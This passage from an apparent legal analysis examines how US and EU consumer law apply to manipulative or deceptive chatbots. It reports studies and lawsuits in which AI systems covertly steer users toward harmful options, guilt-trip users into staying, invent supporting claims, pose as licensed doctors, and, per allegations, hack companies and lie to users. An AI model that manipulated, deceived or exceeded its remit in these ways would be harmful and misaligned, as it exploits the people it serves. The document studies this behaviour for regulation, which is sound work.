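| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. All five tactics tested kept people longer than the neutral reply did. Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect. With the other tactics, anger led people to send more messages, often short protests. Enjoyment explained none of the increases. In a sample of 250 people who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to stay out of politeness. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen.

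People who read replies that used pleading, pressure or restraint were more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint kept people longest and produced no measurable backlash, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tracked only user numbers and complaints would therefore have good reason to keep using the hint.

The groups differed only in a single reply, so this is good evidence that a tactic changed behaviour. But the behaviour was minor, since the largest effect was an extra 82 seconds of chat and nobody paid anything. The participants also said goodbye because the researchers told them to. These results do not show whether staying a little longer is a decision that consumer law protects.

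### Assistants told to manipulate

In other experiments, researchers gave an assistant a harmful aim and measured how far people followed the assistant. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people imaginary problems about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to one of three assistants and rated the options again. The first assistant tried to help, the second had a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, and the third had the same hidden aim plus a list of established psychological tactics.

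In the financial problems, people moved to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the second assistant and 60% with the third. The rate with the helpful assistant was 28% according to the paper's results section and 36% according to its abstract. In the personal problems, the rates were 42% with the second assistant, 41% with the third and 13% with the helpful one. Most participants described the manipulative assistants as helpful.

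These gaps probably overstate the effect of manipulation. The researchers designed the helpful assistant to benefit the user, although it did not push people towards any option. After talking to it, people moved to the best option in 32% of the financial cases and 28% of the personal ones. The gaps may therefore reflect both the harm of bad advice and the loss of good advice. The choices were also hypothetical. More interestingly, the psychological tactics added almost nothing to the effect of the hidden aim.

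Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found much the same in a far larger study, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. Some talked to a model that was told to covertly promote one side and to use manipulative tactics such as fear, guilt and false urgency. Others talked to a model that had the same hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A third group read cards that also favoured one side.

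In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to do so, and in 8.8% even when the researchers gave it only the goal. The two versions changed beliefs and behaviour to a similar degree in most of the tests. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people and sowing doubt were associated with more. These are simple correlations, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

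The topic mattered more than the tactics. In finance, both versions of the model changed more minds than the cards did and led more people to stake a small bonus on the investment. In public policy, they changed opinions and willingness to sign a petition, but not donations. In health, they sometimes did worse than the cards. Evidence that a chatbot changed people's beliefs therefore does not prove that it changed their spending.

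Both studies pose a problem for rules that define manipulation by its techniques. A manipulative sentence in a transcript is poor evidence that the conversation changed anyone's decision. A system with a hidden aim can also influence decisions just as effectively without the recognised techniques, if it selects information to serve that aim.

### Political persuasion and the role of facts

The most detailed evidence on why people change their minds in a conversation with an AI comes from large experiments on political persuasion, a subject mostly outside consumer law. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which later appeared in *Science*, 76,977 adults in the UK discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

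When told simply to be as persuasive as possible, the models moved opinions by 8.3 points on average compared with a control group. When told to supply facts and evidence, they moved opinions by 10.6 points, more than with storytelling, moral appeals or any of the other strategies. Conversations with more checkable claims also tended to be more persuasive. After a month, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

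Personalisation, which meant giving the models information about a participant's views and background, added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them.

Training for persuasion often mattered more than model size. In one method, researchers trained a separate model on past conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least twelve replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. This closely resembles the process that produces learned tactics in a shop, except that the goal is to change an opinion rather than make a sale. The method added 2.3 points to the effect of open models and made a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.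 It added much less to the effect of leading commercial models.

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. No one had asked for false statements, so this result supports Willis's prediction with real people. It does not show that the false claims persuaded people. A model that makes 25 claims in a conversation instead of ten may just make more mistakes, and the experiment did not randomly assign some people to hear true claims and others to hear false ones. None of the sales experiments did so either, which leaves a gap in the evidence for deception law.

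Newer studies extend these findings. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, winners of a persuasion contest and elite debaters, including four world champions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour as well as opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who read a general warning before the conversation were harder to persuade. This warning worked better than the warning and labels Salvi and colleagues tested, although their participants were choosing a book, which differs from resisting a political argument.

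These experiments all set up a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead let people talk about whatever they liked. They built a general assistant, recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it and gave them four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version that argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

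The hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation, which the researchers gave to a different group at the end, moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The hidden persuasion changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, and the open conversation changed it by 21. The assistant had few opportunities to persuade people covertly, and it usually raised basic income in passing. Of the people with the persuasive version, 40% never had a conversation that mentioned basic income, even after the researchers began suggesting economic topics. If the persuasion affected only the other 60%, its effect on them was still only 0.057 standard deviations.

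Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk. Their reasoning is less reassuring about sales, because a customer who opens a shop's chat window has already raised the subject of buying, which gives the chatbot an opening every time. A general assistant that slips product recommendations into other conversations is closer to the situation in the basic-income study, so its influence may be similarly weak.

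### Average effects and susceptible people

A tactic that works on only a few people can be hard to see in an average. In the warranty example, the fear pitch triples sales among customers with money worries, but across all customers it raises sales by less than one percentage point compared with plain facts.

Experiments have not properly tested whether vulnerable people are more susceptible to AI influence, partly for ethical reasons. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone whose physical or mental health put them at risk of distress. Among the remaining participants, lower self-esteem was associated with more harmful financial choices. So were unemployment and greater trust in AI, but those links could be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues found clear differences between India and two Western countries, and listed the exploitation of vulnerable groups as a subject for future work.

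The small effect of personalisation in politics does not rule out larger effects elsewhere. The models in that study adapted their arguments to people's opinions and demographics, which is different from detecting that someone is frightened or short of money. Akbulut and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Matz and colleagues in which messages tailored to psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive. In the book experiment, too, people chose sponsored books more often when the descriptions were personalised. The chatbots of Williams and colleagues searched for susceptible people among simulated users, but no sales experiment has yet let a system do this with real customers and then measured how much more those customers bought.

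Who is tested can therefore decide a case. A trial on all the shop's customers would need about 10,300 chats per pitch to show that the fear pitch outsells plain facts, while a trial on customers with money worries would need about 180. A regulator that tested only the general public could easily conclude that the fear pitch makes no difference.

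## When a chatbot's statement or silence is deceptive

A regulator can prove deception without running an experiment on customers. It starts by asking what a reasonable buyer would have understood from the words of the conversation, so a chat log can supply most of the evidence. The American and EU tests both treat a chatbot's statement about a product much like a statement in a leaflet. They are harder to apply when the chatbot is itself the product, or when the problem is something the chatbot left out.

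### The American test

Under the FTC's 1983 statement, a representation or omission is deceptive only if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or how they use it.

A *representation* can be implicit, because the FTC judges the overall impression. Suppose a customer asks whether the manufacturer's guarantee covers a burst hose, and the shop's chatbot replies by describing only the $90 warranty. He will probably conclude that the guarantee doesn't cover the hose.

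An *omission* is deceptive when it makes something the seller said a half-truth. If the chatbot warns that a new pump costs $180 but leaves out that the manufacturer would replace it free for the first two years, the warning is accurate but misleading. Complete silence is harder to challenge as deceptive. In *International Harvester* (1984), the FTC decided that a tractor maker's silence about a rare fuel hazard had not deceived farmers. Buyers hold many mistaken beliefs about products, and the agency did not want to blame sellers for all of them. It found the silence unfair instead, which required proof of substantial injury.

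How a *reasonable consumer* would understand a statement depends on the setting, which in a chat includes everything the customer has already written. An answer that is clear to a well-informed buyer may mislead someone who has just said he doesn't know what his guarantee covers. The FTC adjusts its standard for groups that a seller targets, but whether it would do so for a single customer is uncertain.

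The FTC presumes that express claims are *material*, meaning that they matter to buyers, and it usually presumes the same of claims about safety or cost. It also presumes that an implied claim is material if the seller intended to make it. Nobody intends the implied claims in a learned tactic, so the FTC might need other evidence that they affected buyers. The shop's records could provide it. If the system kept a sentence because more customers bought after reading it, the sentence probably mattered to them, as long as the versions the system compared differed in little else.

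*Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the UDAP statutes in all fifty states also let consumers sue. But the statutes have large gaps. Twenty-one states exempt insurance companies and fourteen exempt utilities, so the same sentence may violate the statute if an appliance shop's chatbot says it but be exempt if an insurer's chatbot does.

### The EU rules on misleading actions and omissions

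The UCPD deals with deception in two articles. Under Article 6, a trader misleads by giving false information, or by presenting true information in a way likely to deceive the average consumer. The deception must concern a listed subject, such as the product's benefits and risks, its price, the need for a repair, the trader's qualifications or the buyer's legal rights. It must also be likely to lead the consumer to take a transactional decision they would not otherwise have taken.

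A trader breaches Article 7 by leaving out information that the average consumer needs for an informed decision, if the omission is likely to change that decision. Hiding the information, or giving it unclearly or too late, also counts as an omission, as does failing to disclose a commercial purpose that isn't clear from the context. Courts allow for the limits of the medium, such as the length of a short radio advertisement, but a chatbot nearly always has room to include the missing information.

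The half-truth about the $180 pump could violate both Article 7 and the American ban on deception. If the chatbot had never mentioned repair costs or the guarantee, the American ban might not apply, but Article 7 still could.

The EU Court of Justice's judgment in *UPC Magyarország* (2015) is particularly relevant to chatbots. A cable company gave one customer the wrong dates for a billing period, and he paid for service he no longer wanted. The court held that a single mistaken statement to a single consumer can be a misleading practice. It did not matter that the company made an honest mistake or that the customer could have found the right dates himself.

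In *CHS Tour Services* (2013), a travel agency advertised certain hotels as available only through its own brochure. The hotels had promised this by contract but broke the promise. The court held that a statement that meets the test in Article 6 is unlawful even if the trader took proper care. A shop therefore could not defend a false statement by showing that it had chosen its chatbot carefully or that the error occurred in only one chat.

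The FTC is unlikely to bring a case over a single deceptive chat, because it must believe that the case would serve the public interest. The customer or a state attorney general would be more likely to sue.

### Pitch B and the rule on prior evidence

Pitch B includes the claim that "most who skip cover regret it". This is an objective claim because a survey could test whether more than half of those customers regret their choice. American law requires a seller to have a reasonable basis for such a claim before making it. The FTC reasons that an objective claim implies that the seller has evidence for it. The shop has none, so the pitch is deceptive even if the claim is true.

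The FTC applies this rule to AI companies' own advertising. In its case against Workado, which Sayyed lists, the FTC alleged that the company advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing showed 53% accuracy on general text. The amount of evidence a seller needs depends partly on the cost of the evidence and the harm a false claim would do. A decent customer survey might be enough to support a claim about a $90 warranty.

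The other elements are not hard to establish. The claim is express, so the FTC would presume it material, and a reasonable customer could easily believe that a shop knows how its customers feel. The sales figures also support this. Under the learned policy, the chatbot sends pitch B to 8,000 ordinary customers and sells 400 warranties, compared with the 320 it would have sold by giving them plain facts. About 80 people, or one buyer in five, bought because of the pitch.

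The shop might argue that the average consumer ignored the claim, because those 80 people are only 1% of the customers who read it. But many more may have believed it and still decided not to buy. The UCPD also states that the average-consumer test is not statistical, so a court can decide for itself how a typical buyer would react.

In the EU, pitch B would probably be a misleading action because it exaggerates the benefit of the warranty. Article 12 of the UCPD lets a court or authority demand evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader cannot supply it, but it doesn't expressly require the trader to have had the evidence before making the claim. If the shop commissioned a survey after a complaint and found that 60% of customers regretted skipping the warranty, it might be able to rely on the result in the EU, but the evidence would come too late in the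 United States.

The American timing rule is awkward for a chatbot that writes its own sentences, because nobody can check the evidence for a claim that it has not yet composed. The shop could comply by limiting the chatbot's objective claims to a list checked in advance, much as Tannenbaum trained Javo to stay within the catalogue. The chatbot might then learn vaguer lines such as "you'll be glad you have it", which courts usually treat as opinion. It could also return to the fear pitch, which contains no false statement and so mostly raises questions outside deception law.

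### Invented facts and general disclaimers

Language models sometimes produce plausible statements with no factual basis, which developers call *hallucinations*. Gillis and colleagues argue that some hallucinations meet the American legal definition of deception. They point out that companies already use chatbots for tax preparation, healthcare and insurance, where customers expect authoritative answers and a wrong answer can harm them.

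Federal law also bans "abusive" practices in consumer finance, including those that take unreasonable advantage of a customer's reliance on the firm. Gillis and colleagues give as examples a mortgage company's chatbot that misstates repayment terms and a tax chatbot that invents deductions. Most state laws have no such ban, and the federal one would not normally cover the appliance shop's warranty.

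The FTC took a narrower view in the policy statement it proposed in July 2026. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026), the agency does not think hallucinations in themselves raise a Section 5 issue, although a company may deceive people by misstating how likely hallucinations are. This departs from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 guidance on chatbots.

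The two views conflict less if one considers what the company is selling. When a general assistant gets a historical date wrong, the error resembles a product defect, and any deception is more likely to be in what the company promised about accuracy. When a shop's chatbot invents a three-year guarantee, the shop has made a false claim about its goods. The FTC's proposal concerns companies that market AI systems, so it offers little protection to a shop that uses one to sell washing machines.

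The proposal also leaves it unclear how to classify tactics that a system learns. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC contrasts errors caused by technical limits with intentional steering that puts an undisclosed objective ahead of the user's own. Pitch B may have begun as a hallucination, but the system kept using it because it sold warranties. It was no longer a random error, but no one at the shop had designed it. The ordinary deception test requires neither label, so it would be a mistake to treat the proposal's two categories as complete.

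Many companies rely on general disclaimers. ChatGPT displays a notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. Microsoft's healthcare agent attaches a message that its answers do not replace professional advice. Gillis and colleagues doubt that such notices will always protect a company, because people may still reasonably rely on an answer that seems authoritative. They compare the notices with the fine print in *FTC v. FleetCor*, a 2022 case about advertisements for fuel cards. The court found that "tiny, inscrutable print" did not correct the overall impression that the advertisements gave about savings.

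A disclaimer helps if it changes what a reasonable person believes when they make their decision. "I can't confirm the length of your guarantee; it is on page 2 of the manual" does this, because it identifies the doubtful fact and where to check it. A permanent notice that the chatbot may make mistakes doesn't identify which statement to doubt, and it is of little use when the customer cannot check the fact, as with the claim about other customers' regret. In the EU, the *UPC* judgment further weakens the argument that the customer could have checked when a company gives wrong information about its own service.

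A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may itself mislead customers. It implies that errors are accidental and could favor either the seller or the customer, but training a chatbot on sales tends to preserve the errors that help it sell. A customer who allowed for ordinary mistakes would still underestimate the risk.

### False claims to be human or qualified

A chatbot that claims to be a person makes an express false statement, but it is less clear whether the statement matters to a buyer. The sharp fall in purchases in the 2019 loan experiment is strong evidence that it does, but Javo later sold well while presenting itself as an AI.

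Some versions of the claim are plainly about the product. A chatbot that writes "I have this machine at home and it has never leaked" about a washing machine is inventing both a customer and that customer's experience with it. The UCPD lists falsely presenting oneself as a consumer among the practices that are always unfair, so a regulator in the EU might not have to prove that the statement affected anyone.

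False qualifications are more dangerous, since people may follow the advice of someone they take for a doctor. Article 6 specifically covers deception about the qualifications of a trader or its agent. In the United States, a Pennsylvania state agency has instead relied on rules against unlicensed medical practice in a case against Character.AI, a company that offers companion chatbots. Taylor, Friedman and Waltz (2026), in *Compliance in the wild west*, describe allegations that some of the company's chatbots posed as psychiatrists, claimed to hold Pennsylvania medical licences, and offered users assessments and treatment recommendations. The agency wants a court to stop the company from offering the bots as medical providers. The court gave Character.AI until 1 September 2026 to answer.

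A licensing case has an advantage for the state over a deception case because users' beliefs should matter less. In a deception case, the company could argue that no reasonable user would believe a fictional character's credentials, but licensing rules focus on the claim to be licensed and the practice of medicine. Taylor and colleagues point out that regulators in virtually every state could bring a similar case.

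### Rules that require bots to identify themselves

A growing number of laws require a chatbot to disclose that it is a bot, whether or not it has claimed to be human. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) compares the American laws. The table lists four of them alongside the general ban on deception and Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

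| Rule | Conversations it covers | When someone must disclose the bot |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on deception | Commercial dealings | People would not expect a bot, and knowing about it would be likely to affect their choice or conduct |
| Maine | Any trade or commerce with a consumer | The bot may mislead consumers into thinking it is human |
| New Jersey | Sale or advertising of merchandise or real estate | At the start of every such conversation |
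| California | Commercial transactions | The user of the bot intends to mislead the person about its identity, in order to deceive them about the content and encourage the deal |
| Utah | Consumer transactions that use generative AI | The consumer asks, unless the seller has already made it clear |
| AI Act, Article 50 | Any direct interaction with a person, commercial or not | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious that the system is an AI |

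Most of these rules are broader than the ban on deception, because nobody has to show that the bot's identity affected a purchase. In Maine, a plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone was misled or harmed. Article 50 also covers non-commercial conversations, such as those with a bot that answers questions for a charity. Its exception for obvious cases depends on what a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person would notice, which is nearly the same as the average-consumer standard.

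California's law is much narrower because it requires both intent to mislead about the bot's identity and a particular purpose for the deception. If a chatbot learned to call itself "Sarah from the service team" because customers responded well to a human name, the shop may have had no such intent. Maine's rule would still apply, because it depends on the likely effect on the customer.

Article 50 requires the provider, usually the developer, to design the system so that people learn they are dealing with an AI. A shop that only deploys the chatbot is still subject to the UCPD. Some American laws go further for sensitive uses. Utah requires licensed professionals to disclose generative AI prominently at the start of high-risk interactions and has a separate law on mental health chatbots. New York and California have disclosure laws for companion chatbots, which were prompted more by fears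 of emotional and other harm than by commercial deception.

All of these rules are also narrower than the ban on deception because they deal only with identity. A chatbot can introduce itself as an AI and then tell customers that most people who skip cover regret it. A firm that complies fully with Article 50 may still breach the UCPD by making that claim.

### Paid recommendations presented as neutral

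The rules on hidden advertising are older than chatbots. The FTC treats an advertisement as deceptive if its format leads people to mistake it for independent content, and it expects endorsers to disclose any payment that would affect how people judge the endorsement. In the EU, the UCPD's list of banned practices includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content and paid placement in search results that the trader does not clearly disclose. For listed practices, a regulator does not have to prove any effect on a purchase.

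The directive defines ranking by the prominence that a trader gives to products, whatever technology it uses. The rule on search results therefore seems to apply when someone asks a shopping assistant for the best washing machine and it names a model whose maker paid for the position. A trader could still argue that a conversation is not a "search query", so a regulator would be wise to rely on Article 7 as well.

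The case is weaker when a shop's own chatbot favours the brand with the highest profit margin. No outside company has paid for the recommendation, and customers generally know that a shop wants to sell to them. But they may still be misled if the chatbot describes itself as impartial or claims to have compared the whole market.

To show that a hidden promotion was material, a regulator could cite the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues. Some people in it gave up their book only after learning that the shop had promoted it, so a company would struggle to argue that the promotion mattered to no one.

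Disclosure works less well as a remedy than the legal rules imply. "Sponsored" labels made little difference in that experiment, so a label can make the payment lawful while leaving the advice nearly as influential. Slanted descriptions like those the chatbots wrote might break the rules on half-truths and overall presentation even when every promoted product has a label.

### Reassurance about the product's own safety

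Companies make safety claims in advertisements and public reports, and their chatbots may make more in conversation. A chatbot might tell a worried user that doctors have reviewed its medical advice, or that nobody else can read what she types. Both are specific claims about a product that people could reasonably act on. The model may have produced them without access to any record of reviews or privacy settings, so the company needs to check such claims in advance.

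Vague words are harder to judge. "You're safe with me" could be a statement about data security, a comforting phrase or an opinion. The surrounding conversation may show which one is meant, for example if the user had just asked whether the company stores her messages.

The American test fits these cases fairly well, because a claim can be material if it affects how someone uses a product she already has. In the EU, a lawyer would have to connect the reassurance to a transactional decision. This is easy if the user subscribes because of the reassurance, but harder if she only confides more in a free service. In its 2021 guidance on the UCPD, the European Commission interprets "transactional decision" broadly enough to include continuing to use a service, but the guidance does not bind the courts.

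### The states' suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general have begun to test how far the old statutes apply to chatbots. Taylor and colleagues describe a December 2025 letter in which attorneys general from more than 40 states and territories complained to major AI companies about their chatbots' "sycophantic and delusional outputs".

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, in a suit that also names its chief executive, Sam Altman. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already begun an investigation, and *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* (Rohrer, 2026) reports that he later widened it to consider criminal charges. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, Florida accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence. This accusation concerns the effects of the chatbot's conversations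 and does not depend on anyone having seen an advertisement.

On 28 September, Uthmeier asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing models without outside safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors. He argues that the company has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*). Earlier that month, a federal judge returned the case to the state courts (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling settled which court should hear the consumer-protection claims, not whether they were true.

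A larger group of states sued OpenAI in mid-October, each in its own courts. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) counts at least eight: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, which filed on 14 October, and Iowa. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman. According to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, the state alleges that the chatbot often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children.

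In their marketing claim, the eight states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT underwent adequate safety testing while it undermined safety in pursuit of profit. The Arizona Attorney General's Office presents the state's case as deception in the title of its announcement, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. This is a conventional deception claim. A court can compare the company's public statements with its internal records, although it will have to decide what consumers understood by "adequate" testing.

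The lawsuits also accuse ChatGPT of giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging paranoia and coaching people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that the chatbot encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. The states also allege that it pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people.

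Some of these allegations fit the deception test better than others. Wrong medical advice can be a false statement that a user relies on. Coaching someone to kill himself may involve no false statement, so the states would have a better argument under the ban on unfair practices. Pretended compassion falls between the two. A court would have to decide whether a warm reply implies that the software cares, and whether a reasonable user, or a reasonable teenager, would believe it.

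OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The states had also accused it of creating AI agents that hacked other companies and lied to users, and it said it was reviewing what it calls "misaligned models". AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that outside experts review the chatbot's behaviour for the company. It also reports OpenAI's claim that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, mostly for learning and similar uses. Laura Zimmerman of the watchdog group Common Sense Media questioned the value of these figures and whether OpenAI knows which users are children. A low average is also compatible with a small number of teenagers talking to the chatbot for hours.

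Many of the alleged events may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger safeguards. That could affect what a court orders the company to do now, but it would not excuse earlier violations. No court has ruled on the states' allegations, and a settlement could end the cases before one does. In August, Meta ended a trial by settling claims by nearly every state over harm to children for $18 billion and agreeing to new safety measures.

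### The FTC's inquiries and its proposed policy statement

The FTC is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the agency had confirmed subpoenaing both companies over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. These could show a gap between what the companies promised and what they knew, which would support a case about their marketing. Records of incidents could also support a case about how their systems behaved.

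Later that month, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A subpoena requires a company to supply evidence but does not accuse it of breaking the law.

The FTC's proposed policy statement could affect the states' role. An executive order of December 2025 told the agency to explain when federal deception law overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". In its announcement, the FTC used Colorado's AI law as an example and said that federal law overrides such a law by implication where the two conflict. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that Colorado has since repealed and replaced the law the order criticised.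 Under the proposal, a company that distorts its system's answers to comply with a state law would still have to disclose the distortion, and could not hide the disclosure in its terms of service.

The two serving commissioners voted to publish the proposal, and the FTC took comments until 31 July 2026. The media advocacy group Free Press (2026) stressed in its comment that the agency would still have to meet the usual test for deception. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, objected that the government may not appoint itself the arbiter of truth. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026) urged the FTC to base any statement on an accurate understanding of how AI models work.

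Even a final policy statement would only explain how the FTC reads Section 5, and a court could disagree. The proposal also seems to pose little threat to the laws the states are using against OpenAI. A state that sues over false safety claims is enforcing much the same rule as the FTC, and a law that makes a chatbot identify itself requires it to say something true.

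## When influence without a falsehood is unlawful

The rules on deception do not cover pitch C, the fear pitch, if it leaves out nothing important. American and EU consumer law both have other bans that can apply without a falsehood, but these require proof of something else, such as an injury or an impaired decision.

The same bans matter for companion apps. Suppose a user types that she has to go, and her companion replies that it will be hurt if she leaves. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, a reply like this kept people about half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye. A lawyer might argue that the claim to be hurt is false, but the companion could make her feel just as guilty without that claim, such as by mentioning how long she stayed away last time.

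### The American ban on unfair practices

The FTC once gave a broad reading to the ban on unfair practices in Section 5. In 1978 it proposed limits on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and Techdirt's *The FTC’s National Nanny Returns* (2026) recalls that the Washington Post mocked the plan and Congress then curbed the agency. The FTC adopted a narrower definition of unfairness in 1980, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it meets three conditions:

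- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury

Injury usually means lost money, and the FTC can add up small losses to many people. Among the shop's 2,000 worried customers, pitch C sells 160 more warranties than plain facts would, for $14,400. The injury is smaller than that because the buyers did get a warranty. If it covers only the pump, which costs $180 to replace, and one pump in five fails while covered, the warranty is worth $36 on average. Each buyer then overpays by $54, for a total of $8,640. For a national chain with many times as many chats, the total could easily be substantial.

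But a man who could not find $180 in an emergency may sensibly pay more than $36 to be rid of the risk. The customers whom pitch C frightens are also the ones for whom insurance makes most sense. A regulator would have to show that this warranty was bad value for them, and showing that they bought it out of fear would not be enough. The fear itself is unlikely to qualify as the injury, since the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness ordinarily excludes purely emotional harm.

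Avoidability is a larger obstacle. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a harm is not unfair if consumers made a free and informed choice that led to it. The worried customer knows the price and can decline. But the 1980 statement also covers sales techniques that exploit an obstacle to free decision-making, including undue influence over highly susceptible buyers. Its example is the sale of fraudulent cures to cancer patients, which is far worse than a truthful remark about repair bills. Pitch C therefore probably isn't unfair, unless the chatbot kept pressing a customer who had already refused or was in serious distress.

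The shop would have more trouble with the condition on benefits. A warranty can help the people who buy it, but the practice at issue is the fear pitch, and the shop could sell the same warranty with plain facts. Its only answer would be that fear persuaded some people to buy cover they needed.

The case against the companion app's farewell is weakest on injury, because half a minute of unwanted chat is not a substantial loss. An investigator would need evidence of greater harm, such as subscriptions that people kept out of guilt or damage to their health. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, argues that a chatbot can worsen a person's state of mind over weeks, months or years through conversations that seem insignificant one at a time. A case about such accumulated harm would have to examine how the app treated lonely or depressed users in general, and its goodbyes would be only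 part of the evidence. Most users can close the app, though a child or a dependent user might be less able to leave. The operator could point to few benefits from such replies, since the wellness app Flourish managed without them.

### Abusive practices in consumer finance

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added a ban on abusive practices by companies that provide consumer financial products and services. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a practice is abusive if it materially interferes with a consumer's ability to understand a product's terms. It is also abusive if it takes unreasonable advantage of the consumer's lack of understanding, inability to protect his own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company to act in his interests. Unlike the unfairness test, this definition does not require a substantial injury or a weighing of benefits.

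The ban does not cover an appliance shop that sells a warranty for cash. It could cover a lender whose chatbot uses pitch C to sell payment insurance to a borrower who has mentioned losing shifts at work. The borrower understands the terms, and fear alone may not amount to an inability to protect his interests. The case is much stronger if the chatbot has told him it will find whatever suits him best, because he may then reasonably rely on it to act for him.

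The ban is the American rule best suited to addressing the exploitation of trust, but it does not cover a companion app that offers no financial product. Users may rely on such an app far more than a borrower relies on a lender's chatbot.

### The EU's general clause and aggressive practices

The UCPD bans misleading practices, aggressive practices and, through a general clause in Article 5, other unfair ones. Under the general clause, a practice is unfair if it falls short of *professional diligence* and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to do so. Professional diligence is the skill and care that consumers may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. A practice *materially distorts* consumers' behaviour if it appreciably impairs their ability to make an informed decision and so leads them to make a transactional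 decision they would not otherwise have made.

A practice is aggressive under Article 8 if it uses harassment, coercion or undue influence, significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct, and is likely to change a transactional decision. *Undue influence* means exploiting a position of power to apply pressure, even without threatening force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. Article 9 lists factors to consider, such as the timing and persistence of the practice and whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement.

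The leading case on influence of this kind is *Compass Banca* (C-646/22). Between 2015 and 2018, an Italian bank offered insurance to people taking out personal loans. The policies were optional and covered events unrelated to the loan, but customers signed both contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority concluded that customers widely saw the two as a single offer, and it fined the bank €4.7 million for an aggressive practice. The bank had refused the authority's request to leave seven days between the signatures. Italy's Council of State then asked the EU court whether the average consumer should be understood to have limited rationality, and whether "framing" an offer in this way is aggressive in itself.

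The Court of Justice (2024) accepted in its judgment of 14 November that cognitive biases can affect even a reasonably observant consumer. But a national court must find it "duly established" that the practice, in the particular situation, was capable of affecting such a consumer enough to materially distort his behaviour; a risk of bias is not enough. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, explains that the court did not regard framing alone as undue influence, because framing does not involve acts of pressure. Framing might still be misleading. Once an authority has established that a practice is unfair, it may order a waiting period if no less restrictive measure would work as well.

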